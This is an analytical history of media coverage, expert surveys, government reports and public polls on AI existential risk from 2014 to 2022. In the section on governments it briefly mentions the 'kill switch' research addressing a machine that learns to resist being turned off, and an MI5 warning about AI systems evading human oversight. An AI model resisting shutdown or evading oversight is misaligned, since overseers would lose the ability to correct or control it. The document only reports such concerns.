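Gates's statement of 28 January 2015 was easy to quote because he said in one short sentence that he was in the camp concerned about superintelligence. Quartz printed the Reddit user's question along with his answer, but its headline focused on who he agreed with: "Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking". Gates had written that he did not understand why "some people" were not concerned. Engadget's headline, "Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI", replaced "some people" with "we", which extended his complaint to everybody.

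Later writers shortened Gates's statement further. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* opens with Musk's tweet about nuclear weapons, then quotes Hawking's sentence about the end of the human race, and then reports that Gates "also cautioned" that he was in the concerned camp. The passage omits the useful early stage that Gates expected and his timescale of decades. Next to Hawking's sentence, Gates's "concerned" looks like concern about extinction, which he had never mentioned.

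The day after the BBC interview, Silicon Republic called Musk and Hawking a "duo", and Gates added his own warning within two months. By May 2015, Krakovna (2015) was complaining in *What AI researchers say about risks from AI* that the media "relentlessly" focused on these public figures' concerns. She pointed readers to the blogger Scott Alexander's survey of what prestigious AI researchers had said on the subject. Krakovna was a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which had received a donation from Musk because of his concern about AI.

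The list of Hawking, Musk and Gates appealed to journalists because it offered a physicist, an entrepreneur and a software magnate, each with one memorable line, and they could use it without explaining why a machine might resist being switched off. But it made three different claims look the same and obscured the fact that only Musk had asked for regulation.

In *From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis at the University of Delaware, Obozintsev (2018) argues that news stories misrepresented Hawking, Musk and Gates in ways that may have alarmed the public. She quotes Musk's complaint to *Fortune* about "straw man, hyperbole things", in which he denied wanting to stop AI and said it had great benefits. Her examples of alarmist headlines include *Fortune*'s own "We Should be as Scared of Artificial Intelligence as Elon Musk Is" and CNN's "Robots: Our New Overlords". To show that the men were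 more moderate than this, she writes that all three had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, but Gates's name is not on the institute's list of prominent signatories.

### What Twitter recorded

Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, applied the social amplification framework to Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to find out when and how users began to associate AI with risk in significant numbers. They found that the risk users associated with AI was mostly existential, and that this image became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. They concluded that experts who took public positions, rather than actual disasters, had so far driven this perception.

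The conclusion is surprising because the framework's standard cases, such as Three Mile Island, begin with an accident. Automated systems had already caused trouble by 2014. Neri and Cozman cite the official findings on the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and a report on the faulty trades by the firm Knight that disrupted markets in August 2012. If their dating is right, neither event did as much to link AI with risk on Twitter as a few public statements did in 2014.

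Neri and Cozman also count new companies and institutes among the secondary effects, and they mention the White House's policy initiative on AI as an example of an institutional response. They note that these consequences can be good or neutral. They also describe risks unrelated to extinction. Some feminist groups object to sex robots because they expect the machines to worsen discrimination and stereotypes, while some religious conservatives object on moral grounds.

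The timing fits the claim that the warnings mattered. Musk's demon speech and Hawking's interview both came in the last quarter of 2014, and Gates's answer and the open letter followed in January 2015. But timing is most of the evidence, and other events happened around then too. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014, and *Ex Machina*, a film about a robot that outwits her makers, reached British cinemas in January 2015. Neri and Cozman acknowledge that showing how the perception spread would require a network analysis, which would reconstruct who passed the message to whom. The word "experts" may also mislead, because if Musk and Hawking moved opinion, their fame may have counted for more than expertise.

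On Twitter, AI risk came to mean mainly existential risk, but this does not imply that users were mainly afraid of AI. If, for example, 5% of tweets about AI mentioned a risk and 60% of those were about extinction, only 3% of tweets about AI would be about extinction.

Two 2017 studies found Twitter users cheerful about AI. Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati (2017) compared ordinary users who posted about AI with experts who did the same. Both groups were optimistic about AI's progress, though the experts were more negative. A later version, *Tweeting AI* (Manikonda and Kambhampati, 2017), again found that the groups differed in their emotions and interests. These findings don't contradict Neri and Cozman, who asked instead what people meant by AI's risks. Both studies covered only people who post about AI, and they may like the subject more than most people do.

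Tweets are also a poor guide to the wider public. Most people do not tweet, and a small minority of users write a large share of the posts. Some accounts belong to newspapers and companies, so a rise in tweets about extinction may partly reflect a rise in headlines. A person who posts Hawking's sentence may agree with it or be mocking it, as Dazed was. At best, a rise in such tweets shows that people who tweet about AI were paying more attention to the subject. It cannot show that anyone began to think extinction more likely, and it leaves out people who worried a little but posted nothing.

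### What researchers found when they counted the news

Studies that measured media coverage of AI found that most of it was not gloomy. AI researchers have nonetheless often blamed the press for frightening people. A few years after Hawking's interview, Zachary Lipton, then an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University, called the coverage "sensationalised crap" in the *Guardian*.

The longest detailed record comes from the *New York Times*. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Fast and Horvitz searched the more than 3 million articles that the newspaper published between January 1986 and May 2016 for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Horvitz is the Microsoft research director who had signed the open letter. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to read more than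 8,000 paragraphs. Three workers rated each paragraph on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed. Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI nevertheless grew, and by the end of the period it was more than triple its level in the 1980s. Concern about AI's effect on jobs also rose sharply. These trends are compatible with mostly optimistic coverage. For example, a newspaper might print 50 articles on AI in one year, two of which (4%) mention loss of control, and years later print 200 articles, 24 of which (12%) mention it. The share would have tripled and there would be twelve times as many alarming articles, but 88% of the coverage would still not mention the subject. A reader who remembers the alarming articles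 will feel that the press has become obsessed with killer machines.

The number of articles on AI began to climb steeply in late 2009, five years before Hawking and Musk gave their warnings. Fast and Horvitz call the cause unclear, but note that the climb followed advances in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar in California, where computer scientists discussed the long-term future of AI. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind that meeting. In 2015 the newspaper was using "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking" as shorthand for those who worry about AI, a concern that scientists had already brought to its front page.

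The loss-of-control trend rests on little data, since the workers found only 231 mentions in thirty years of coverage. Fast and Horvitz counted a mention if at least one of three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong. At that rate, about 44 of the 231 mentions would be mistakes (0.19 × 231). Mistakes could explain a tripling only if workers misread recent paragraphs much more often than old ones, which seems unlikely.

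Fast and Horvitz then tested whether the trend held outside the newspaper. They trained a program on the workers' labels and ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. When they checked 100 posts by hand, the program's precision was 80%. The share of posts about loss of control rose much as it had in the *Times*. They took this as some evidence that the newspaper reflects public attitudes, but the evidence is weak because people who discuss AI on Reddit read the same news and often post links to it.

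British coverage looked more like business news. Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), written for the Reuters Institute at Oxford, analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream UK news outlets. According to the Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives, from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, nearly twice the share that relied on academics and six times the share that relied on government. Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem. The researchers worried that the press was too credulous about AI, which is nearly the reverse of Lipton's complaint.

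Musk appeared in 12% of the articles, a large share for one person, but that figure does not separate his warnings from his products, which included cars with self-driving features. The warnings may have drawn attention partly because industry led the coverage. Reporters used to asking chief executives what AI could do would naturally quote one on what might go wrong, and Musk and Gates were two of the most famous business leaders in the world.

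Garvey and Maskal (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, used the name "Terminator Syndrome" for the belief that negative coverage, and images from the film in particular, are to blame for public concern about AI. They considered the belief harmful because it can discourage scientists from engaging with journalists and the public. To test whether coverage was negative, they ran Google's sentiment analysis software, which scores the emotional tone of text, on news from 1956 to 2018. They found that the evidence did not support the claim of negative coverage. The publisher's summary, in Medical Xpress' *Digital health in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), made the stronger claim that most of the coverage was positive.

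Sentiment analysis software is a crude way to judge whether AI news was hostile. Fast and Horvitz had pointed out that traditional sentiment analysis does not capture optimism and pessimism, which is why they paid people to read the coverage. The software could rate "The brilliant physicist admires the remarkable machines that will replace us" as positive because the sentence is full of pleasant words. Software that analyzes only text also misses images, such as a picture of a Terminator above an article. Garvey and Maskal still have a good case against the idea that AI news was hostile overall, but coverage of Hawking's interview did use film images.

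Other studies also found mostly positive coverage, though how positive depended on the subject. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* found that 78 of 90 newspaper articles about AI in health, or 87%, were hopeful and only four were negative. Most of the articles came from British papers, and stories about diagnosing disease are unlikely to discuss a hostile superintelligence. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites a review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, which found that most research reported "largely positive evaluations" of AI and an emphasis on economics.

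Press coverage in these years was not alarmist on average, but few readers saw a representative sample of it. An article count gives a story about a new phone the same weight as one about Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race, although dozens of outlets repeated the warning and people told their friends about it. The counts don't measure what readers remembered.

To test part of this, Obozintsev examined 64 stories and segments from three major newspapers and a cable news network. Most were positive, and the two most common frames were social progress and "Pandora's box", her term for the story of an invention that escapes its makers. She then gave students an article with one of these frames, both or neither. Those who read the article with both frames reported stronger positive emotions, and she found no other discernible effect on the students' emotions or opinions. The experiment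 used one article and students from one university, so it cannot establish how years of headlines affect readers. But in their own words, many of the students still described AI in terms of the threatening computers and killer robots of films, which they had known long before the study.

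## How AI researchers and governments answered, 2014 to 2018

Many AI researchers disliked the warnings as much as the pictures of killer robots that newspapers printed beside them. They objected that superintelligence was too distant to worry about, that Hawking, Musk and Gates were not AI experts, and that alarm would harm useful research. But David Dowe, the computer scientist who answered Hawking in The Conversation, shared his concern. The two sides also argued over what surveys of AI experts showed. Meanwhile, governments began to write policy for the new wave of AI.

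### Whether the danger was too distant

Days after Musk's demon speech, O'Reilly, a publisher of computing books, ran an article arguing that people greatly over-hyped AI's achievements. Its author thought deep learning researchers were happy to recognise human faces with 80% accuracy, and doubted claims of 97.5%. That November, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, wrote that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI at any time in the next few hundred years. In a later essay, he explained that he would never have entered the field if he had thought human-level AI was impossible, but that people might not be clever enough to build it. He expected it to be "far, far further away" than many pundits did.

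Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, gave the best-known version of the objection. In 2015 he said that he didn't work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. His comparison implies that the problem is distant and that nobody can usefully work on it yet, just as nobody can plan for crowding in a Martian city without knowing what the city would look like.

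Some critics doubted the forecasts themselves. The Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, quoted in Galanos's *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), mocked believers in the singularity for choosing dates close enough to worry about but too far off for them to be proved wrong in their lifetimes. Even Müller and Bostrom, in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), noted that predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", whatever the year.

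Those who had warned about AI replied that their case did not depend on advanced AI arriving soon. In December 2014, Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* that he and Nick Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted safety research to start because they thought it would need several decades, as managing climate change does. Dowe quoted a 1967 passage in which Ray Solomonoff took a similar position. Solomonoff saw no prospect of very intelligent machines in the near future, but he called the dangers very serious and wanted many people to think about them beforehand.

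The important question was how long the safety work would take and how much of it people could do early. If superintelligence were 40 years away and learning to control it took 30 years, researchers could wait only ten years to start. If it took five, they could wait 35 years and then work with a much better idea of the machine. Nobody could show which case was closer to the truth. Muehlhauser conceded that the problem might look less daunting after a few more decades of AI research, and that countries might solve it together, as they had with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

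Two years later, Stuart Russell and the Yale political scientist Allan Dafoe added a historical example in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about what is possible. But enthusiasts have been wrong too, including I. J. Good, who thought ultraintelligence would probably arrive before 2000.

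### Whether the speakers knew enough, and whether they did harm

In July 2017, Mark Zuckerberg said in a live Facebook video that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were being "pretty irresponsible". He argued that opposing AI meant opposing safer cars and better diagnosis of disease. Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited". More than a year later, *The future of Artificial Intelligence*, a PoliticsHome article by the Liberal Democrats' digital spokesperson in the House of Lords, still introduced the subject by contrasting the two men's views. Neither man was an AI researcher, so Musk's lack of credentials was no reason to believe Zuckerberg instead.

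The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, had gone further in January 2016. It gave its annual Luddite Award, which mocks resistance to new technology, to "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse, including Musk and Hawking. The label fitted Musk badly, since he had co-founded OpenAI the month before and neither he nor Hawking wanted AI research to stop. Dafoe and Russell answered a similar charge by comparing people who warn about AI to nuclear engineers, who can study how a reactor might melt down without ignoring the benefits of cheap electricity.

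They also pointed out that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had all raised the risk, so celebrities had not brought the idea in from outside the field. Researchers were already divided in 1972, when Donald Michie, a founder of British AI research, polled 67 computer scientists working in or near AI. According to Müller and Bostrom, about half of those who answered his question on an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

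In 2015 the writer Ramez Naam listed AI researchers who were not worried, and Scott Alexander replied on Slate Star Codex with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a list of those who were. Alexander included only full professors with highly cited papers and well-respected scientists in industry. His list refutes the claim that no serious researcher was worried, but it can't show how common the worry was, because he chose the names for their views. He also thought that sceptics and believers mostly differed in emphasis, since both said that a few bright people should look into the problem and that nobody should panic.

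Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology, made the most careful version of the complaint about expertise. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) followed public statements from 2014 to 2018 and called speakers like Hawking "expanding experts", people with undeniable expertise in one field who used their standing to speak about another. Neri and Cozman had counted such speakers simply as experts in their study of Twitter. Galanos considered these speakers' knowledge of AI questionable and recommended including AI experts in policymaking. Galanos also wanted researchers to examine these speakers' links to the new institutes that study future risks. Bostrom alone had ties to four of them (Galanos, 2023).

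The criticism is a good reason to give less weight to Hawking, Musk and Gates as authorities, but not to reject the argument they borrowed, which AI researchers such as Russell also made.

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence reported in *AI in the UK* (2018) that many researchers feared "overly negative or outlandish" depictions of AI could turn the public against it and make their work harder. Other witnesses worried more about excessive promises. AI had lost funding and credibility in the mid-1970s and again around 1990, after researchers promised more than they could deliver. The statistician David Spiegelhalter told the committee that there was "utter puff" in the media, but held AI researchers ultimately responsible for clarity. Many of the 25 British AI specialists whom Galanos interviewed between 2017 and 2019 admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly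 to win funding.

Private investment in AI continued after the warnings. The McKinsey Global Institute, a research arm of the consulting firm, estimated that venture capital and private equity firms invested $5 billion to $8 billion in AI in 2016, more than three times as much as in 2013. The warnings may have slowed this growth, but Galanos (2023) raises the possibility that they sped it up, citing marketing research in which bad publicity increased sales of little-known products by making people aware of them.

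### What the 18 percent measured

Both camps could name distinguished supporters, so the next step was to count opinions, which Müller and Bostrom had already done in 2012 and 2013. They emailed 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied. They asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is close to AGI. They then told people to assume that such a machine would exist at some point, and to divide 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

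| Group | Replies | Year by which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI and its risks | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
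| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

The 18% is therefore an average probability, not the share of experts who expected a catastrophe. Several reports in May 2015 got this wrong. *What AI Experts Think About the Existential Risk of AI* (DaveS7, 2015), a post on the technology site Slashdot, quoted The Epoch Times as reporting that "a full 18 percent believe" superintelligence would unleash an existential catastrophe. Three days later, the computer security company Sophos published *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (2015).

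An average of 18% does not show how the respondents' opinions were distributed. If 100 experts each gave a probability of 18%, none of them would expect a catastrophe. The average would also be 18% if ten experts gave 90% and ninety gave 10%, or if 18 were certain of catastrophe and 82 ruled it out. The headline would be roughly right only in the last case.

Even when read correctly, the figure is not reassuring, since few people would board a plane that engineers gave, on average, an 18% chance of crashing. The mix of respondents weakens the figure more. People from the AGI conferences, which Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organised, made up 42% of the respondents and gave the highest probability of catastrophe. Without them, the average falls to about 12%. It is about 7% for the two groups made up mostly of technical AI researchers, the Greek association and the most-cited authors. In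 2014, Muehlhauser used the 8% from the most-cited authors and correctly described it as an average.

The people who didn't reply may also have thought differently. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused because he considered the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more responses. They found no sign in these that non-respondents expected machine intelligence later, but three responses are far too few to settle the matter.

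### Etzioni's poll and the rejoinder

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought that Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, a title it gives for sustained contributions to AI. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces the question, which quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows replied:

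- In the next 10 years: nobody.
- In the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5%, or six people.
- In more than 25 years: 67.5%, or 54 people.
- Never: 25%, or 20 people.

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he counted 92.5% of the fellows as agreeing with him. *MIT Technology Review* published his article that September under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", which it later softened to "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think".

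Dafoe and Russell replied that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell was one of the fellows who had ticked "more than 25 years", and he was surprised to be counted among the unworried. They wrote that Bostrom had asked about harm, and that more than half of the most-cited authors who answered his survey gave at least a 15% chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. That is a fair reading of the data, but it rests on 29 people, and "on balance bad" covers much milder results than extinction. The magazine described Dafoe only as a Yale professor, but he was also a research associate at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which publicised the reply.

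The two surveys are compatible because they measured different things. Someone whose views matched the medians of the most-cited authors would give an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2050, and then an even chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years. Etzioni's 25 years ended in 2041, so she would have to tick "more than 25 years" in his survey. She could also consistently believe that the machine would have an 8% chance of causing an existential catastrophe when it came. Etzioni was right that hardly any fellows expected superintelligence soon, but as Dafoe and Russell correctly pointed out, this did not show that the fellows thought it safe.

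The remaining disagreement was about urgency. Etzioni had told Inverse, an online magazine, that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 to 100 years, but was neither urgent nor imminent. Dafoe and Russell asked whether people should also ignore climate change because its worst effects were more than 25 years away. In a friendly published reply, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that a new White House report had eased that concern.

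### What governments did with the warnings

Galanos (2019) traces the influence of the famous commentators in policy documents from the European Union, Britain and the United States. Hawking's name appears in such documents. The main reports of these years mentioned superintelligence, but their recommendations were about other things.

The White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2016, agreed with experts in industry that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that fears about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. It argued that the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with existing ones, such as unsafe or unfair systems. In a February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robots, the European Parliament accepted that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term,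 and asked for a register of advanced robots, a code of ethics and clear rules on who pays when a robot does damage.

British politicians took up the subject after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) quoted Hawking and his co-authors' warning that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever", but only to illustrate a debate about whether general AI was possible at all. Its own proposals were about skills, funding and a standing commission to set principles for AI. It came closer to such warnings when it described work by DeepMind and Oxford academics on a "kill switch", code that would let people interrupt an AI system repeatedly without the system learning to avoid the interruptions. The work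 addressed Steve Omohundro's problem of a machine that resists being turned off, and the committee learned of the work from a news report.

Galanos also found an "overall absence of experts" in these debates, which fits the newspapers of 2014 much better than the Commons inquiry. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) lists Stephen Muggleton, a professor who spoke for AAAI, among the witnesses on 24 May 2016. The Royal Society and four institutes concerned with existential risk sent written evidence, and the committee's members visited DeepMind.

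The House of Lords committee also heard from both sides, including written evidence from Simon Beard of the Cambridge institute CSER and testimony in person from Bostrom. The Lords considered superintelligence but set it aside. In April 2018 they wrote that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality", and that its real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". They worried about biased decisions, a few companies' control of data, and lost jobs. They thought AI-specific regulation was inappropriate at that stage and proposed five principles for a voluntary code. One was that nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

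Two days after publication, UK Human Rights Blog's *Can we build AI that doesn't turn on us* (2018) presented the committee's proposed code as a way to reduce the risks of AI outstripping human intelligence. The full headline also asked whether it was already too late. The blog had used the committee's work to illustrate a fear that the committee had tried to calm.

The Lords also faced the opposite criticism from The Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank, which complained that by concentrating on the mundane they might have missed an existential risk. It named Hawking, Musk and Gates as people who took that risk seriously, and noted that Bostrom had not gone into the danger when he testified, though his institute's written evidence did. When the Lords debated the report that November, the astronomer Martin Rees, a co-founder of CSER, an institute on existential risk, praised it as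 "timely and balanced". He also accepted much of what the sceptics said about the present, describing AI as "still at the baby stage" (Rees, 2018, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*).

### The timing argument in 2026

None of the 80 AAAI fellows expected superintelligence within ten years, and when that period ended in March 2026, no machine was much smarter than the best people in practically every field. But AI was by then improving much faster than many sceptics had expected. Systems that answer in ordinary language now settle mathematical problems that had gone unsolved for decades. Experts in a 2017 survey cited by The Entrepreneurs Network expected on average that AI would write high-school essays by 2026, but students were handing in AI-written essays before the end of 2022. Etzioni's "10 to 25 years" covers 2026 to 2041, and many forecasts now fall within that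 range.

*New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a 2020 essay in which Etzioni listed signs that would warn that AGI was near. They included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test, such as puzzles about which person or thing a pronoun refers to. Language models have since mastered the pronoun puzzles, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, though not everywhere or in all conditions. AI systems help with diagnosis but do not replace doctors.

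Politicians have become less dismissive. According to the House of Lords Library, the Lords debated how to keep advanced AI controllable in January 2026, after the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had warned of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the government, answering a separate question that month, said the definition of superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it were still debated.

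The claim that early safety work would be premature has held up better than the claim that there was plenty of time. Much of the theory of 2014 was about machines that maximise a fixed goal. Deep learning, which produced today's systems, received only a small share of the grants Musk funded, and researchers have had to develop many of their methods on language models that did not exist then. But if Muehlhauser was right that the work needs several decades, and superintelligence arrives in the 2030s, researchers who waited until the danger was close would have had too little time.

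## What polls found before ChatGPT, 2015 to 2022

AI researchers who disliked the warnings feared they would turn the public against AI, but in early 2014 there were no figures for how many people thought AI might destroy humanity. Pollsters began asking within days of Hawking's BBC interview, and over the next five years their published figures ranged from 12% to 57%.

### The polls that followed the warnings

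On 15 December 2014, thirteen days after the BBC published Hawking's warning that AI could end humanity, YouGov's *Young people most worried about A.I. apocalypse* (2014) reported how Americans answered a question about it. 27% said that AI probably would end humanity and 50% said that it probably would not. Hawking had said "could", so someone who agreed with him completely might still have chosen "probably would not". Most of those who chose that answer must have expected full AI, since 78% of the whole sample thought that scientists would develop it some day.

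Monmouth University polled 1,005 American adults by telephone between 30 March and 2 April 2015, starting the day after Gates and Musk discussed AI at Boao. Interviewers asked how worried people were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". In response, 44% were worried (16% very and 28% somewhat) and 55% were not (28% not too worried and 27% not at all). The question came late in the interview, and earlier ones about lost jobs and about armed drones that decide which buildings to attack may have raised the share who said they were worried.

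The British Science Association commissioned a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 people. Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016) reported that 36% saw AI as a threat to humanity's long-term survival. In April 2017 Morning Consult asked 2,200 Americans whether AI was "humanity's greatest existential threat", a phrase close to one Musk had used at MIT. Half agreed and 31% disagreed, as Scherer (2017) reported in *Poll Shows Strong Support for AI Regulation Though Respondents Admit Limited Knowledge*.

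The most detailed survey of these years came from the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, questioned 2,000 American adults in June 2018. They described high-level machine intelligence much as Müller and Bostrom had, as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person, and asked how it would affect humanity overall in the long run. Of the respondents, 26% expected a good effect, 22% expected a bad one on balance, and 12% chose "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction.

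The highest figure came from an online survey of 1,004 registered voters, conducted on 17 and 18 April 2019 by the firm HarrisX and the website of the pollster Scott Rasmussen. Their release, *57% of voters believe that Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) is threat to the human race* (2019), counted everyone who called AI at least "somewhat of a threat". Hot Air soon published a blog post titled *Poll: A majority now recognize the threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), but the figure had already been a majority, at 54%, the previous November, and a three-point rise between two polls of this size could easily be chance.

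| Date | Respondents | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Americans (YouGov) | Will AI end humanity, as Hawking predicted it could? | 27% probably, 50% probably not |
| March–April 2015 | 1,005 American adults (Monmouth University) | How worried are you that AI could threaten the human race's existence? | 44% worried, 55% not |
| March 2016 | Over 2,000 Britons (Business Insider) | Is AI a threat to humanity's long-term survival? | 36% yes |
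| April 2017 | 2,200 Americans (Scherer) | Is AI humanity's greatest existential threat? | 50% agree, 31% disagree |
| June 2018 | 2,000 American adults (Zhang and Dafoe) | What will high-level machine intelligence do to humanity in the long run? | 34% bad, including 12% extremely bad |
| April 2019 | 1,004 registered American voters (HarrisX release) | Is AI a threat to the human race? | 57% at least somewhat, 43% no |

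### How much of the spread is wording

Most of the spread probably doesn't reflect a real change in opinion between 2014 and 2019, because American polls from 2018 alone produced nearly the whole range. The share who saw a danger was 12% or 34% in Zhang and Dafoe's survey, depending on which answers count, and 54% in the HarrisX poll. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, found that 32% thought AI was a threat to humans and 24% thought it was not, according to AI Impacts.

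Poll results depend heavily on how pollsters treat people who have no view. In the Brookings poll, 32% saw a threat and 44% took neither side. HarrisX's results, 57% and 43%, include no undecided group. Among Brookings respondents who took a side, 57% saw a threat (32 / 56), the same as in the HarrisX poll. The exact match is luck, but it suggests that the two polls may have found similar opinions despite looking 25 points apart. The treatment of undecided people also explains part of the gap between YouGov and Monmouth. About 23% gave YouGov neither answer, and among those who did choose, 35% thought AI would probably end humanity (27 / 77). Monmouth's interviewers recorded "don't know" only when someone volunteered it, and 1% did. The rest of that gap may exist because people can worry about a danger without thinking it likely.

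The 50% agreement with Morning Consult's statement is probably the least reliable figure in the table. People tend to agree with statements pollsters give them, particularly on subjects they have not thought about, and nearly half of this sample had heard little or nothing about AI. Agreeing also meant ranking AI above nuclear war and climate change, but the question mentioned neither.

The share of people giving the strongest answer varied much less. In 2015, 16% told Monmouth they were very worried, and in 2019, 16% told HarrisX that the threat was very serious. The combined share answering "very" or "somewhat" rose from 44% to 57%, entirely because more people chose "somewhat". The two polls used different questions and sampled different populations, so the matching figures don't prove that opinion stayed the same, but they also give no sign that the most frightened group was growing.

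### Who worried, and how much they knew

Worry varied most by education in Monmouth's poll. Of those with a high school education or less, 54% were worried about humanity's existence, compared with 45% of those with some college education and 28% of graduates. People who relied heavily on technology were also less worried (36%) than those who did not rely on it at all (56%).

Women were only slightly more likely than men to be worried (45% to 42%), but they were more likely to be very worried (20% to 12%). In 2018, 39% of men and only 25% of women supported developing high-level machine intelligence. The Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of Zhang and Dafoe's report, contrasts this with the claim that fear of advanced AI is mainly a male preoccupation, which Steven Pinker had explained by evolutionary psychology. The claim is not true of the public,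 though it may be true of people who write about superintelligence.

The polls disagree on age. YouGov found that 38% of Americans under 30 thought AI would probably end humanity, compared with 17% of those over 65. Less than four months later, Monmouth found 42% of those aged 18 to 34 worried, compared with 49% of those aged 55 and over. Monmouth's age gap is small enough to be chance, since each group had only about 320 people, but YouGov's is not. HarrisX also found younger voters slightly more concerned. Perhaps younger people are more willing to believe the prediction, and older people more willing to say that a new technology worries them.

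Many respondents had heard little or nothing about AI. In 2015, 30% of Americans told Monmouth that they had not heard the term "artificial intelligence", and only 12% had heard a lot about recent developments. In 2017, 21% told Morning Consult that they had seen, read or heard nothing at all about AI. Zhang and Dafoe asked some respondents which of ten technologies used AI. All ten use AI or machine learning. Most respondents picked driverless cars and social robots, but only 36% picked Google Search and 29% Google Translate. They seem to have associated AI more with robots than with software they already used.

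### Where AI ranked among other dangers

Zhang and Dafoe also asked about 15 global risks, each of which could seriously harm at least a tenth of the world's population. Every respondent saw five of them at random, and 573 people judged "harmful consequences of artificial intelligence". Respondents rated AI and synthetic biology as the two least likely risks and expected them to do about as much damage as a failure to address climate change, which ranked near the bottom on that measure. On average, they gave AI roughly a 44% chance of causing such harm within ten years, according to the answers printed in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*. They gave weapons of mass destruction 49%, and their estimates together implied that about eight of the 15 disasters would happen within a decade. People probably stayed near the middle of the scale, which makes the ranking more informative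 than the percentages.

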